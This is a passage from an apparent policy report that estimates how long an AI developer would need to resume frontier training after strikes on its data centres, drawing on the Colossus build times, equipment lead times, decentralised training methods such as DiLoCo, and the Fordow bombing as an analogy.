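Musk's post, which Fortune (2024) quotes, is dated 2 September 2024, so the 122 days must have started around 3 May. Fortune reports that xAI chose the site only in June. But the energy research firm Cleanview found that the first mobile generators arrived four months before the cluster started up, which fits early May. The choice probably became public in June, and the claim of 122 days looks sound for the first 100,000 chips.

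Some later accounts exaggerate the speed of construction. Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos (2026) write in *SpaceX 10GW in 2027* that xAI built 300 megawatts of capacity in the 122 days. That is probably the capacity of the enlarged site, since 100,000 H100s need only about half as much power. According to Data Center Frontier's *xAI's AI Factories*, the company also says it doubled the number of chips in another 92 days, but Epoch AI dates the doubling to 17 February 2025, 168 days after Musk's post.

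xAI saved time by moving into a vacant Electrolux factory and by bringing in generators instead of waiting for a full grid connection. It also ran gas turbines before it had formal air permits, which is one reason Phillips-Robins and colleagues consider the project unrepresentative.

The 122-day count also leaves out any time xAI had already spent waiting for chips. A company can't install 100,000 chips in four months unless its supplier has already promised most of them. Musk's next expansion depended on obtaining 50,000 newer chips. The count therefore shows how fast a company can house and power chips it already has or will soon receive. Colossus is good evidence about moving chips that survive an attack, but much weaker evidence about replacing destroyed ones.

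### Colossus 2 and the plans beyond it

xAI merged into SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, in February 2026, as The Decoder reports. Anthropic now uses the original Colossus. Its successor, Colossus 2, grew in stages, according to Epoch AI.

| Date | Chips installed | Power for computing equipment |
|---|---|---|
| 28 February 2025 | None; land clearing begins | None |
| 19 October 2025 | About 110,000 | 239 megawatts |
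| 6 April 2026 | About 220,000 | 490 megawatts |
| 15 June 2026 | At least 440,000 | 946 megawatts |
| 25 February 2027 (forecast) | Not stated | 1,531 megawatts |

The first cluster took less than eight months from land clearing, again with the help of an existing building. That was slower than the original Colossus, but the site quadrupled over the next eight months.

Colossus 2 did most of this without a large grid connection. Focal News' *Musk's Colossus 2 AI Data Center Now Drawing Power From TVA Grid* (2026) reports that the site had connected to the regional grid by 1 December, adding what Musk said was nearly a gigawatt of demand. Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026) notes that the utility had not confirmed the amount or a date, and that its last documented approval was for more than 100 megawatts. Before connecting, the site relied mainly on gas turbines, so it avoided waiting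 for a grid connection, one of the longest waits in data centre construction.

SpaceX wants to go faster still. Knuhtsen, Ontiveros and Patel (2026), in *Elon Is Doing It Again*, count 3.6 gigawatts under construction and expect the next building near Memphis to take about four months. They work for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that has been consistently optimistic about SpaceX's plans. A finished building may also stand idle while workers install and connect the equipment. When Epoch AI lacks better information, it assumes 150 days between a finished roof and first operation. *SpaceX Colossus 3 Named for 6 GW Cochise County Data Center* (Voltgrid News, 2026) describes a further site in Arizona, which is still only a proposal.

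### How long other builders take

Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated how long a major operator needs to get the first part of a 100-megawatt AI data centre running.

| Country | Months to first operation |
|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 22 |
| United States | 24 |
| United Kingdom | 34 |
| South Korea | 40 |
| Germany | 42 |

The figures start from the date a company announces the project or begins construction, so they omit earlier work on land and permits. They also omit the year or so the site takes to reach full capacity. The estimate for the Emirates does not include the effects of the war with Iran.

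Most of the variation in build time comes from electricity. Among the large American projects in Epoch AI's database, those that generate their own power started up after 13 months on average, compared with 25 months for those that waited for the grid. Building design matters too. An older Meta design took two to two and a half years to build, according to an interview summary by TBPN Digest (2026).

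The Carnegie estimates don't cover China. Knuhtsen and colleagues think SpaceX may now build faster than Chinese companies, which implies that Chinese companies had been the fastest. Phillips-Robins and colleagues say the Chinese government can override local opposition and speed up permits, and that China has more than enough land and power for every chip it could plausibly make. A Chinese developer could therefore probably replace a data hall quickly but might struggle to get enough chips to fill it.

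### What a developer would have to replace

| Item | Current wait for an ordinary buyer | Possible shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Building | About 2 years; 4 to 5 months for the fastest builder | An empty factory or warehouse |
| Large transformer | 2 to 4 years | On-site power, spares, or another project's order |
| Smaller on-site transformers | More than 40 weeks | Another project's order |
| Large gas turbines | 2 to 3 years or more | Smaller, mobile or second-hand units |
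| Cooling | About 6 months to install the first 200 megawatts at Colossus 2 | Mobile coolers |
| AI chips | 3 to 5 months to rent a large new cluster from SpaceX; purchases depend on existing orders | Chips in commercial use |
| Memory for new chips | One leading maker has sold its output through 2029 | Supply already under contract |

The cooling figure is the time xAI took to go from clearing land to installing 121 chillers. A supplier with a backlog of orders might take longer to deliver that many.

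Estimates of the wait for a large transformer vary. Wood Mackenzie's *Mind the gap* gives an average of 128 weeks in the second quarter of 2025, and Global Data Center Hub's *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (2026) still used that figure in August 2026. Seattle DJC's *Short supplies of crucial equipment stymie changes to US electricity grid* (2026) says an order can take more than three years, and pv magazine (2026) cites PwC analysts who put the longest waits at four years. The estimate for smaller transformers comes from Giga Energy, a supplier with an interest in getting customers to order early.

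A rich developer might wait much less. Yury Dvorkin of Johns Hopkins University expects manufacturers to serve the highest bidder first (Tuddenham, 2026, *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion*). Developers also order power equipment years before a project gets final approval, so some equipment is always on its way to sites that don't need it yet. SemiAnalysis describes a growing second-hand market in turbines from failed projects.

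War could lengthen the waits again. Dvorkin's study forecasts that, if demand stays high, the United States will have almost 15 per cent fewer transformers than it needs over the next four years. If unstable trading partners cut their supply of materials by up to 70 per cent, the shortfall grows to about 25 per cent. China makes many critical transformer parts, so it could damage equipment at American data centres and cut off the supply of replacements at the same time.

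### Which item sets the pace

Because these waits overlap, the total delay is roughly the longest wait plus the time to connect and test the equipment. If a new building takes 5 months, on-site power 13 and chips 4, training can't resume for at least 13 months, and finishing the building a month sooner wouldn't change that.

If the chips survive, electricity usually limits how fast a data centre can be rebuilt, because a developer can find or put up a building faster than it can get hundreds of megawatts to it. If the chips are destroyed, replacing them is likely to be harder than getting power. According to another interview summary by TBPN Digest (2026), a buyer in a hurry can get a power turbine by paying well above the usual price, but no one can buy a working factory for advanced chips that way, and a new one takes years to build.

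The memory shortage of 2026 shows how little spare supply there is. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which manufacturers stack and mount beside the processor. *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) traces shortages across many industries to AI companies' demand for this memory. SK Hynix, one of the main producers, expects the shortage to last through 2030, according to *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (Ganglani, 2026). *RAMageddon is ready to rage on through 2030* (Schoon, 2026) reports that the company has already sold its output through 2029.

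Its competitor Samsung expects a worse shortage in 2027 than in 2026. Chen (2026), in *Samsung*, reports that the company is moving 60 to 70 per cent of its capacity into binding multi-year contracts. Han (2026), in *2027 memory capacity reportedly sold out as buyers quietly lock in supply*, reports that manufacturers had settled much of their 2027 allocation by early August 2026. A developer that lost its chips and had no such contract, directly or through its chip supplier, would find very little for sale.

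But memory makers are still delivering to the customers they have promised their output to, and a large AI developer's chip supplier is probably one of them. Colossus 2, for example, gained about 330,000 chips in the 239 days between October 2025 and June 2026, or nearly 1,400 a day. If SpaceX used every new chip as a replacement, at that rate it could replace 110,000 lost chips in about 80 days, or all 440,000 in about ten and a half months. It would have to give up its planned expansion in the meantime, so it would still end up with far fewer chips than it would otherwise have had.

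This assumes that deliveries continue at the old rate, which an attack on the supply chain or a trade embargo could prevent. The shortage may also end sooner than the memory makers expect. *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand* (Wang, 2026) describes investors' fears of oversupply. If the investors are right, an attack on chips in 2028 would cause a shorter delay than the same attack in 2026.

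### Repairing, moving and diverting

Repair makes sense when most of a site survives. The Gulf strikes show that repairs can take more than eight months, though Amazon had little reason to hurry. A developer in a race could restart part of the site first, much as Colossus 2 came into service in stages. The invented 90-day run from the first section has 31 days of work left after the attack. If the developer resumes on half the cluster after 60 days, the run finishes 92 days late. If the developer waits 120 days for the whole cluster, the run finishes 121 days late. Starting early on fewer chips is better in this case, provided the model and its data still fit on them.

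A developer can also move surviving chips to another building. Yandex says it moved its three supercomputers this way, though they were far smaller than a frontier cluster. For about 100,000 chips, the two Memphis projects suggest a wait of four to eight months, which would delay the invented run by about as long. The developer would first have to remove and check the chips, and would then need a building with enough power and cooling. Phillips-Robins and colleagues warn that even new chips may sit in warehouses for lack of electricity, and rescued chips could too.

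The fastest way to resume training is to take over chips that are already running, many of which serve paying customers. Ontiveros and colleagues assume that SpaceX will rent out half the computing capacity it adds in 2027 and keep the rest, mainly for training. SpaceX's contracts with Anthropic and Google allow cancellation on 90 days' notice. A developer that waited the full 90 days for an equally fast cluster would finish the hypothetical run 91 days late. A government that ordered the handover within two weeks could cut the delay to 15 days.

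Diverting a gigawatt of capacity for three months could cost $12.5 billion in lost rent, since SpaceX charges up to about $50 billion a year for that much. A company might refuse to give that up for a competitor's training run, but it would have less reason to refuse if the run was its own or the government was paying. The developer could also claim chips from new orders before anyone had installed them, which would disrupt fewer customers but still require a building with power.

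### Who would pay to rebuild under threat

Large AI sites are expensive but can earn their cost back quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the first 946 megawatts of Colossus 2 cost $35.8 billion, or about $38 million per megawatt. Ontiveros and colleagues expect SpaceX to charge $30 million to $50 million per megawatt a year, and say this would pay back the investment in less than a year. Before running costs, it would take 9 to 15 months on Epoch AI's cost estimate, and 12 to 20 months on Ontiveros and colleagues' own figure of $50 million per megawatt.

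Even at the highest rent, an investor would therefore lose money if another strike succeeded within six months, but might do very well if the site survived for three years. Customers add to the risk because they could give 90 days' notice to cancel as soon as a site looked unsafe. Lenders' worries may affect SpaceX more than Amazon, since Ontiveros and colleagues expect SpaceX to need credit from Nvidia to finance its expansion.

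The cost of rebuilding depends heavily on whether the chips survive. If computing equipment makes up 80 per cent of Colossus 2's cost, as it does in a typical current data centre, replacing everything else would cost about $7 billion.

Insurance would solve only part of the problem. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that war insurance in the Gulf rose nineteen-fold after fighting began, to $5 million for $100 million of cover. At that rate, insuring all of Colossus 2 would cost about $1.8 billion. SpaceX could pay that from its rent of at least $28 billion if it bought a full year of cover. But insurers in the Gulf also lowered the maximum they would cover, and many commercial policies exclude armed conflict. Insurers would be unlikely to take on $35.8 billion of risk at a site that an enemy had already hit.

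Private investors would probably still pay to rebuild somewhere safer, just as Amazon kept investing elsewhere after the Gulf strikes. They would probably want the state to guarantee them against losses or buy the computing capacity in advance before they rebuilt within reach of the same attacker. A government that thought it was racing for superintelligence would have reason to agree, because it would value the finished model for more than its commercial earnings.

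The state could also move a developer up the queue for equipment. Officials in the Emirates can already tell state-owned utilities to put AI projects first. In the United States, a new power connection usually involves several utilities, regulators, landowners and local governments, though an attack on American soil might make them cooperate much faster.

### When recovery takes months and when it takes years

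| Situation after the attack | Rough wait before training resumes |
|---|---|
| The developer can take over another suitable cluster | Two weeks to three months |
| The chips survive, and an empty building and on-site power are available | Four to eight months |
| The chips are lost, but the developer is first in line for new ones and has somewhere to run them | Three months to a year |
| The chips survive, but the site needs a large transformer and has no substitute | Two to four years |
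| The chips are lost, and sanctions or a wider war cut off supplies | Probably years |
| The attacker keeps striking wherever the developer rebuilds | No predictable end |

These ranges are rough because they combine the Memphis projects, current lead times and the invented run. The times measured in months also assume that the developer has money, experienced builders and a government that wants it to succeed. Some of these conditions are easier to arrange before an attack than after. A spare transformer costs little compared with a year of lost training, and a developer can agree in advance which customers will give up their chips.

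Priority also works best when only one developer needs it. If an attacker hit several large sites at once, their owners would compete for the same generators, builders and new chips. Average lead times would then give a better estimate of rebuilding time than the 122 days in Memphis, and even they might be too short.

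## Training one model across many sites

A developer that trains one model at many sites may not have to rebuild anything after an attack, because the surviving sites can continue the run. Wildeford and Delaney listed decentralised training among their reasons for doubting that sabotage would work. When they wrote in early 2025, one of the largest models trained this way over the internet had 10 billion parameters. Developers have since trained one seven times as large, and companies have run a single training job across data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. Whether a frontier developer could rely on this during an attack depends first on how much data the sites must exchange.

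### Why ordinary training needs fast links

When a developer spreads ordinary training over several sites, each site usually holds a complete copy of the model and processes its own share of every batch. The sites must combine their adjustments to the model at every step before continuing, as the chips in a single cluster do. Each parameter has its own adjustment, so each exchange involves about as much data as the model itself.

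If a model has a trillion parameters, each stored in two bytes, one full set of adjustments is 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Sending it takes 16 seconds over a 1-terabit-per-second link and about 44 hours at 100 megabits per second, which is closer to a home connection. Suppose each step also needs 20 seconds of computing, and the hypothetical run from the first section would take 90 days if the sites never had to wait for each other.

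| How often the sites exchange updates | Length of the run at 1 terabit per second | Length of the run at 100 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Every step | 162 days | About 2,000 years |
| Every 500 steps | 90 days | About 4 years |

These figures count one transfer per exchange, but real exchanges move more data because each site must both send and receive. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) makes a similar calculation for DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters. At a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second, training it with an exchange at every step would take 5,000 years.

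Distance matters much less than the capacity of the links between sites. Light in optical fibre covers 4,800 kilometres in about 24 milliseconds, so a developer can train across a continent if it either pays for very high-capacity links or finds a way to send less data.

### How DiLoCo sends less

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, described the best-known way of sending less. They work at Google DeepMind, and the name is short for Distributed Low-Communication. The method works in rounds:

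1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model and its own share of the training data.
2. Each site trains its copy for several hundred steps without contacting the others, so the copies drift apart.
3. Each site works out how far every parameter has moved since the round began.
4. The sites average these movements.
5. An "outer" update applies the average movement to the model from the start of the round, and every site receives the result.

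Suppose a parameter starts a round at 1.00 and ends it at 1.02, 1.04, 1.06 and 1.08 at four different sites. Simple averaging would set it to 1.05. DiLoCo's outer update also uses the changes from earlier rounds, so it might set the parameter higher if those rounds had raised it too. Douillard and colleagues found that simple averaging performed poorly compared with DiLoCo's update.

With 500 steps in each round, the sites exchange data 500 times less often. In the trillion-parameter example, the chips compute for 10,000 seconds, or nearly three hours, between exchanges. A 16-second transfer adds little to that time, but a 44-hour transfer still makes the run 17 times as long. A later version called Streaming DiLoCo sends the model in pieces while the chips keep computing. If the sites could spread the transfer over the whole round, they would need only about 1.6 gigabits per second.

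Letting the copies drift apart could make the model worse, so Douillard and colleagues compared DiLoCo with ordinary training on small models of 60 to 400 million parameters. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. With eight groups of chips and a 150-million-parameter model, DiLoCo reached 15.02, compared with 15.30 for ordinary training with the same time and compute. Exchanging updates every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by 2.9 per cent.

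Later work found a clearer loss in model quality. Epoch AI calculates from the results in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) that going from one group to eight harms the model as much as cutting its training compute by a factor of 1.5. If each further eightfold increase had the same effect, a run would need about 1.8 times the compute on 20 sites, and about six times on 10,000, to match a run on one site. This is a rough extrapolation, and Google DeepMind's newest tests with eight groups show almost no loss.

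### Volunteers on the internet

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes a large company training a model across several of its own clusters from a community pooling its chips over the internet with no central point of control. The two are easy to confuse and share some methods, but they differ enormously in size.

The first well-known training run over the internet was INTELLECT-1, which the company Prime Intellect organised in 2024. It trained a model of 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, using up to 14 machines with eight H100 chips each. The machines exchanged updates every 100 steps. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that they computed for about 38 minutes and then exchanged data for 8.3 minutes, so the chips were training about 82 per cent of the time.

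Lidin and colleagues then trained a much larger model, with 72 billion parameters, on about 1.1 trillion tokens. About 20 participants at a time contributed at least eight of Nvidia's newer B200 chips each. They exchanged updates every 30 steps but compressed them more than 146-fold, by sending only the largest changes and rounding them heavily. Each participant recorded what it left out and added that to later updates. On connections of 110 megabits per second for uploads and 500 for downloads, an exchange took 70 seconds after every 20 minutes of computing, so the chips were training 94.5 per cent of the time.

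The resulting model is about as good as Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, it scored 67.1 per cent and Llama 2 scored 65.6. The newer model was trained on about half as much text, probably of a different quality, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method.

Participants also joined and left during the run. At least 70 took part in total, and on average about 17 contributed to each update. The run didn't depend on any one of them, which is what a developer under attack would want. But losing one volunteer with eight chips is much less disruptive than losing a large data centre.

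Some developers divide the model itself, so that each machine holds only a few of its layers and passes its results to the next. Small machines can then help train a model that none of them could hold alone. Pluralis used more than 1,700 consumer chips to train a model with 7.5 billion parameters. Cruz's *Orion-100B* describes an early run of a model with 100 billion parameters. The model was divided into 16 stages, and training reached about 65 per cent of the speed of an equivalent data centre. The run shows that training at this size can work over the internet, but it doesn't show how good a finished model would be.

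These runs are still tiny compared with frontier runs. Clark (2026) notes in *ImportAI 449* that the Covenant run used roughly 160 chips, while frontier developers use tens or hundreds of thousands. Training the Covenant model took about 4.8 × 10^23 operations, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. Epoch AI's figures imply that xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, took about a thousand times as many.

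The gap between internet runs and the frontier may narrow. Epoch AI found in December 2025 that the largest internet runs had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with five-fold for the frontier. If both trends continued, internet runs would catch up around mid-2031. Epoch AI doubts that they will, because the organisers would have to gather an enormous number of chips. The largest volunteer computing project so far, Folding@home, simulated proteins and at its peak had enough computing power to train a model of GPT-4's generation. Bitcoin's network uses about $30 billion of equipment, roughly the cost of a one-gigawatt AI site, but the equipment's owners earn money from running it.

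Epoch AI therefore expects bandwidth to be a smaller obstacle than chip supply. It also thinks frontier companies are unlikely to train over the internet, since they can afford more efficient data centres. That judgement is about companies trying to save money in peacetime. A government whose largest sites were under attack might accept much less efficient training, and it could order companies to hand over chips that volunteers would not offer.

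### Linked campuses

Large companies can connect their sites with private fibre, which lets them spread a run across sites without changing how training works. Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* Nvidia trained a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres about 1,000 kilometres apart, with about 1,500 chips in each. Together, the two sites ran at more than 96 per cent of the speed of the same number of chips in one place. According to *multicluster training*, an online technical overview, Nvidia has proposed adding support for such links to its standard communication software, which suggests that the practice is becoming mainstream.

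The main reason to link sites is electricity. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* points out that five gigawatts is hard to find in one place and easier to find across several counties or states. Safety can be another reason, as the Emirates' plans for a dispersed AI campus show.

Epoch AI analysed a hypothetical 10-gigawatt training run, about ten times the size of today's largest site, divided among 23 American sites joined by 4,800 kilometres of fibre. The model would have 72 trillion parameters, and the sites would exchange updates at every step, about every five seconds. To keep each exchange under a quarter of a second, neighbouring sites would need links of 6,000 terabits per second, 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable.

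Epoch AI estimates that a network of such links would cost about $410 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of building the data centres. At worst, the exchanges would add five days to a 100-day run. A rich developer could therefore spread a frontier run over half a continent without changing its ordinary training method.

Splitting training across many sites adds links that can fail, requires engineers to coordinate all the sites, and means getting permits in many places. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single large campuses and to link campuses mainly when they want more than about ten gigawatts. Most developers may therefore keep their training concentrated for some time, even though they could disperse it.

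Google DeepMind has combined linked data centres with DiLoCo. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which the groups of chips don't have to finish each round together. Each group trains at its own pace and sends pieces of its model to a central program, which combines the pieces that have arrived and ignores groups that have failed. A group that returns after a long failure copies the current model from one of the others.

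The researchers simulated 1.2 million chips, each failing about once a year, so the cluster had more than one failure a minute on average. Ordinary training that could drop failed chips and continue used 58 per cent of the cluster's time productively. Training in eight separate groups raised this to 88 per cent. When the researchers applied the same pattern of failures to a real model with 5 billion parameters, it averaged 69.8 on text tests, compared with 70.1 for ordinary training without failures.

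*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports training a model of 12 billion parameters across four regions of the United States, with 2 to 5 gigabits per second between them. Training was more than 20 times as fast as with conventional methods over the same links. Existing internet connections between data centres can provide roughly that much capacity, so a developer would not have to lay its own fibre first.

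| Run | Who supplied the chips | Model size | Sites and chips | Reported efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, 2024 | Partners on the internet | 10 billion | Up to 14 machines, 112 chips | Training 82% of the time |
| Covenant-72B, 2026 | Anyone who met the requirements | 72 billion | About 20 participants, 160 chips | Training 94.5% of the time |
| Orion-100B, early run | Owners of single chips on the internet | 100 billion | 16 stages | 65% of data-centre speed |
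| Nvidia test | One company | 340 billion | 2 data centres, about 3,000 chips | 96% of single-site speed |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 2026 | One company | 12 billion | 4 regions | Over 20 times as fast as conventional methods on the same links |

No run in this table combines a frontier-sized model, many distant sites and slow links. Import AI (2025) describes another method, DiLoCoX, whose developers say it can train a 107-billion-parameter model over links of 1 gigabit per second. The newest methods use fairly short rounds. The Covenant run exchanged updates every 30 steps, and Decoupled DiLoCo exchanges each piece of the model every 24 steps, so both depend more on compression or on sending data while the chips compute. The 500-step row in the earlier table may therefore be optimistic for a trillion-parameter model, unless developers find that long rounds still work at that size or combine shorter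 rounds with heavy compression.

### Why reinforcement learning spreads more easily

In reinforcement learning, the chips that produce answers can be far from those that adjust the weights. The machines producing answers also work independently of one another, so if one fails, the run loses only a few answers.

In asynchronous reinforcement learning, the machines can also keep working with a model two to five updates old while the newest version slowly transfers in the background.

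Prime Intellect used this approach for INTELLECT-2, which Epoch AI described in December 2025 as the largest decentralised reinforcement learning run so far. It improved an existing model of 32 billion parameters with answers from more than 800 machines. The system threw out groups of answers that had all scored equally well, since they gave the model nothing to learn from. This shifted even more of the work to the scattered machines, which used four times as much compute as the training chips. (INTELLECT-3, a larger run, went back to a single centralised cluster.)

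If a frontier developer achieved the same ratio, an attacker could destroy every machine that generates answers at one site and reduce the run's total compute only slightly. The fifth of the compute that adjusts the weights would be a more important target, but a smaller cluster is easier to replace, and the developer could choose a replacement from several existing sites. As reinforcement learning takes up more of a model's training, a strike on the largest campus is likely to cause a shorter delay, although the developer still has to complete pretraining first.

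### How many sites an attacker has to disable

Suppose a developer spreads a run over 20 equal sites, and an attack has the same independent chance of disabling each one.

| Chance of disabling each site | Chance that all 20 stop | Chance that no more than three survive |
|---|---|---|
| 95 per cent | 36 per cent | 98 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 12 per cent | 87 per cent |
| 80 per cent | 1 per cent | 41 per cent |

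Even a very capable attacker will probably miss at least one site, but it may still leave the developer with very little computing capacity. Three surviving sites would have 15 per cent of the original capacity. If the attack came at the start of the hypothetical 90-day run, they would need 600 days to finish it, a delay of 510 days. Four would need 450 days, a delay of 360. To delay the run by at least a year, the attacker would therefore have to leave no more than three sites working. Its chance of doing so would be 98 per cent if the strike on each site were 95 per cent reliable, but only 41 per cent if each were 80 per cent reliable.

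A later attack has to disable more sites to cause the same delay. With 30 days of training left, three surviving sites would finish in 200 days, and two would finish in 300. To delay training by a year, the attacker could leave no more than one site working. Even if the attack on each site is 95 per cent reliable, the chance of achieving that is 74 per cent.

Dispersal makes it more likely that some capacity survives, but it doesn't raise the average share that survives. If an attack has a 95 per cent chance of disabling any given site, 5 per cent of capacity survives on average, whether the developer uses one site or 20. A single site would keep everything or lose everything, while 20 sites would probably keep a small part. Keeping a small part is valuable to a developer that wants to finish eventually, but much less valuable to one that is a month ahead of its rival. The attacker also has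 to carry out 20 successful attacks instead of one, which makes the campaign more expensive and harder to keep limited.

The calculation is too favourable to the attacker because it assumes that the developer never adds capacity. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* tested adding chips during a run. The researchers started with four groups of chips and at times increased the number to 16, which cut training time by 38 per cent without making the model noticeably worse. They also mixed two generations of Google's chips, although the slowest groups were at least 18 per cent slower than the fastest. After an attack, a developer could therefore add whatever suitable chips it could find and would not need one large cluster of identical ones. Amazon's customers in the Gulf similarly moved to servers in other regions.

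It could also be too favourable to the developer. The simulated failures were mostly brief, and nobody has published a test in which a large run permanently lost 17 of its 20 sites. The surviving sites would train on much smaller batches, so engineers might have to change the settings. Each site would also have to be big enough to hold and train the whole model, which rules out very small sites for the largest models.

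When every site holds a complete copy, a single surviving site also preserves the model. This isn't true of systems like Orion that divide the model into stages. If 20 sites each held a different part with no duplicate, losing any part would halt the run until the developer restored it elsewhere. An attacker with a 20 per cent chance of disabling each site would have about a 99 per cent chance of causing a halt. Duplicates and checkpoints would shorten the halt, but a developer that spreads its chips without duplicating the model may make the run easier to interrupt.

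### Shared networks, shared software and undiscovered sites

The sites in a real training run would share software and network links, and perhaps an electricity grid or air defences, so they would not succeed or fail independently. In the extreme case, an attack works at every site or at none.

| | 95 per cent reliable | 80 per cent reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Independent sites: all 20 stop | 36 per cent | 1 per cent |
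| Independent sites: no more than three survive | 98 per cent | 41 per cent |
| Sites that fail together: all 20 stop | 95 per cent | 80 per cent |
| Two sites undiscovered, the other 18 independent: no more than three survive | 77 per cent | 10 per cent |

Shared weaknesses help an attacker most when it needs to stop every site. They undo much of the benefit of dispersal, since 20 sites that always fail together are as easy to stop as one. If the attacker only needs to disable most of the sites and is very reliable, shared conditions can slightly reduce its chance of success, because a single mistake may make every attack fail at once.

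Every site runs much the same training software, so an intruder who reached all of them could stop the whole run. A cyberattack is therefore more likely than a kinetic strike to stop all the sites at once, but the outage would probably last only days or weeks because the chips would survive.

An attacker can also join an open network. Lidin and colleagues had to guard against participants who cheated or sent harmful updates. In each round, a checking program applied some participants' updates to the model and measured whether its error on a small sample of data fell. The program also checked whether those participants had trained on their assigned data, and the system limited how much any one participant could change the model. These checks should catch careless or greedy participants, but they weren't designed to catch a foreign intelligence service trying to add a subtle weakness. A government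 would therefore probably allow only trusted sites.

Training across many sites also depends on the network between them. If the sites exchange updates at every step, a broken link can halt the whole run until engineers reroute the traffic or continue with fewer sites. With methods like Decoupled DiLoCo, a site that loses contact can keep training for a while and rejoin later. These methods also need so much less network capacity that ordinary internet connections could serve as a backup for private fibre. The sites still depend on a central program, but it runs on ordinary processors, so a developer could keep a spare elsewhere. Damage to the network leaves the chips intact and delays training only until the sites are reconnected.

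Undiscovered sites help the developer most. If the attacker doesn't know about two of the 20 sites, it has no chance of stopping them all. The chance that no more than three survive falls from 98 to 77 per cent, or from 41 to 10 per cent if each attack is 80 per cent reliable. If the attacker has missed four sites, the chance that no more than three survive is zero. An attacker that wrongly believed it had found every site would also be overconfident in its plan, and might learn of its mistake only when the developer's next model appeared.

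### How easy the sites are to find

Large AI sites are hard to hide, because outsiders can follow their construction through satellite images and permits, as Epoch AI does. A government could also use spying and records of electricity use. Private fibre between sites may leave a trail of construction permits too.

Linking several large campuses does little to conceal them. In Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt plan, the average site would use about 435 megawatts, roughly half as much as the third-largest AI site today. An attacker would have more targets but could probably find nearly all of them. Epoch AI considers computing capacity easy to track whether it is in a few massive data centres or many smaller but still large ones.

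A developer could make the sites smaller. A gigawatt divided among 20 sites is 50 megawatts each, an ordinary size for a commercial data centre. Satellite images would still show the buildings, but not which of them were training the model. If the attacker could see 60 suitable buildings and knew only that 20 belonged to the run, it might have to strike all 60 or accept that some of the 20 would survive. Intercepted traffic, informants or purchase records might narrow the list, though not necessarily in time.

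Volunteer networks are at the other extreme, since a machine with eight chips can sit in almost any office or server room. But a frontier run would need a very large number of these machines. Colossus 2 had at least 440,000 chips by June 2026, enough for 55,000 of them. If Epoch AI's rough rule for the extra compute needed as groups are added held that far, a run on that many machines would need about eight times as much compute for the same result. Someone would also have to buy or requisition the chips, which would be hard to do in secret.

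The most practical choice for a government under attack would probably be to take over part of the capacity of many existing commercial data centres and connect them with a method like Decoupled DiLoCo. Epoch AI counted the equivalent of about 15.7 million H100s worldwide in December 2025, and the largest site had less than 2 per cent of them. But many of the rest are in other countries or already in use, and nobody has shown that the method works for a frontier model. A developer that wanted this option would have to test it before an attack, with its own largest models and the connections it expected to have afterwards.

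## Fordow, the Emirates' AI campus and the protection of buried facilities

A developer whose sites are easy to find can still make them hard to damage, for instance by building underground. The United States severely tested this kind of protection on 22 June 2025, when it bombed Fordow, a uranium enrichment plant that Iran had built inside a mountain. The attack closed the plant. But Iran probably still has most of its highly enriched uranium, and 17 months later outsiders couldn't say how far the bombing had set back its nuclear programme as a whole.

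### How the United States reached a buried plant

Fordow's centrifuge halls reportedly lay at least 80 metres down. The heaviest American bunker-buster bomb can penetrate about 60 metres of ground, according to the Center for Strategic and International Studies' *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity*. Israel had started the war nine days earlier, but it had no weapon that could destroy Iran's most deeply buried sites, as Davenport (2025) points out in *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program*.

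American aircraft dropped 12 of the bombs on Fordow and two on the enrichment plant at Natanz. The rock above Fordow was nominally too thick for the bombs to penetrate, but they struck where ventilation shafts led down to the halls. CSIS infers from the precision of the strikes that the attackers had very good intelligence, possibly including the building plans. General Dan Caine, the most senior American officer, said that two American specialists had studied Fordow for about 15 years. Israel had spent the previous week attacking Iran's air defences, and the American bombers met little or no resistance.

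Few attackers could repeat the Fordow strike against a rival's AI site. Only the United States has both the bomb used there and the stealth bomber that carries it, so a buried American data centre would face weaker weapons than Fordow did. The United States might use the same bomb on a buried Chinese data centre, but China has nuclear weapons and working air defences. Foreign intelligence services would also have had only a few years to study a new AI site, compared with 15 for Fordow.

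### Months, years or "obliterated"

Officials disagreed about the damage from the first day.

| Who made the estimate | Setback to Iran |
|---|---|
| US Defense Intelligence Agency, June 2025 | "Maybe a few months" |
| Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), June 2025 | Enrichment could resume in a matter of months |
| Pentagon, July 2025 | One to two years |
| Tulsi Gabbard, US Director of National Intelligence | Years to rebuild the three main sites |
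| Israel Atomic Energy Commission, June 2025 | "Many years" before Iran could build a weapon |

Some of these officials were talking about enriching any uranium at all, others about rebuilding three large sites or making a bomb. President Trump, who had said the strikes "obliterated" the programme, rejected the lowest estimate. It came from an assessment that the Defense Intelligence Agency issued a day after the attack, when nobody could have known much, and Price, Jalonick and colleagues (2025) learned of it from two people familiar with the assessment. The IAEA said at the time that it couldn't determine the damage inside Fordow's halls with certainty.

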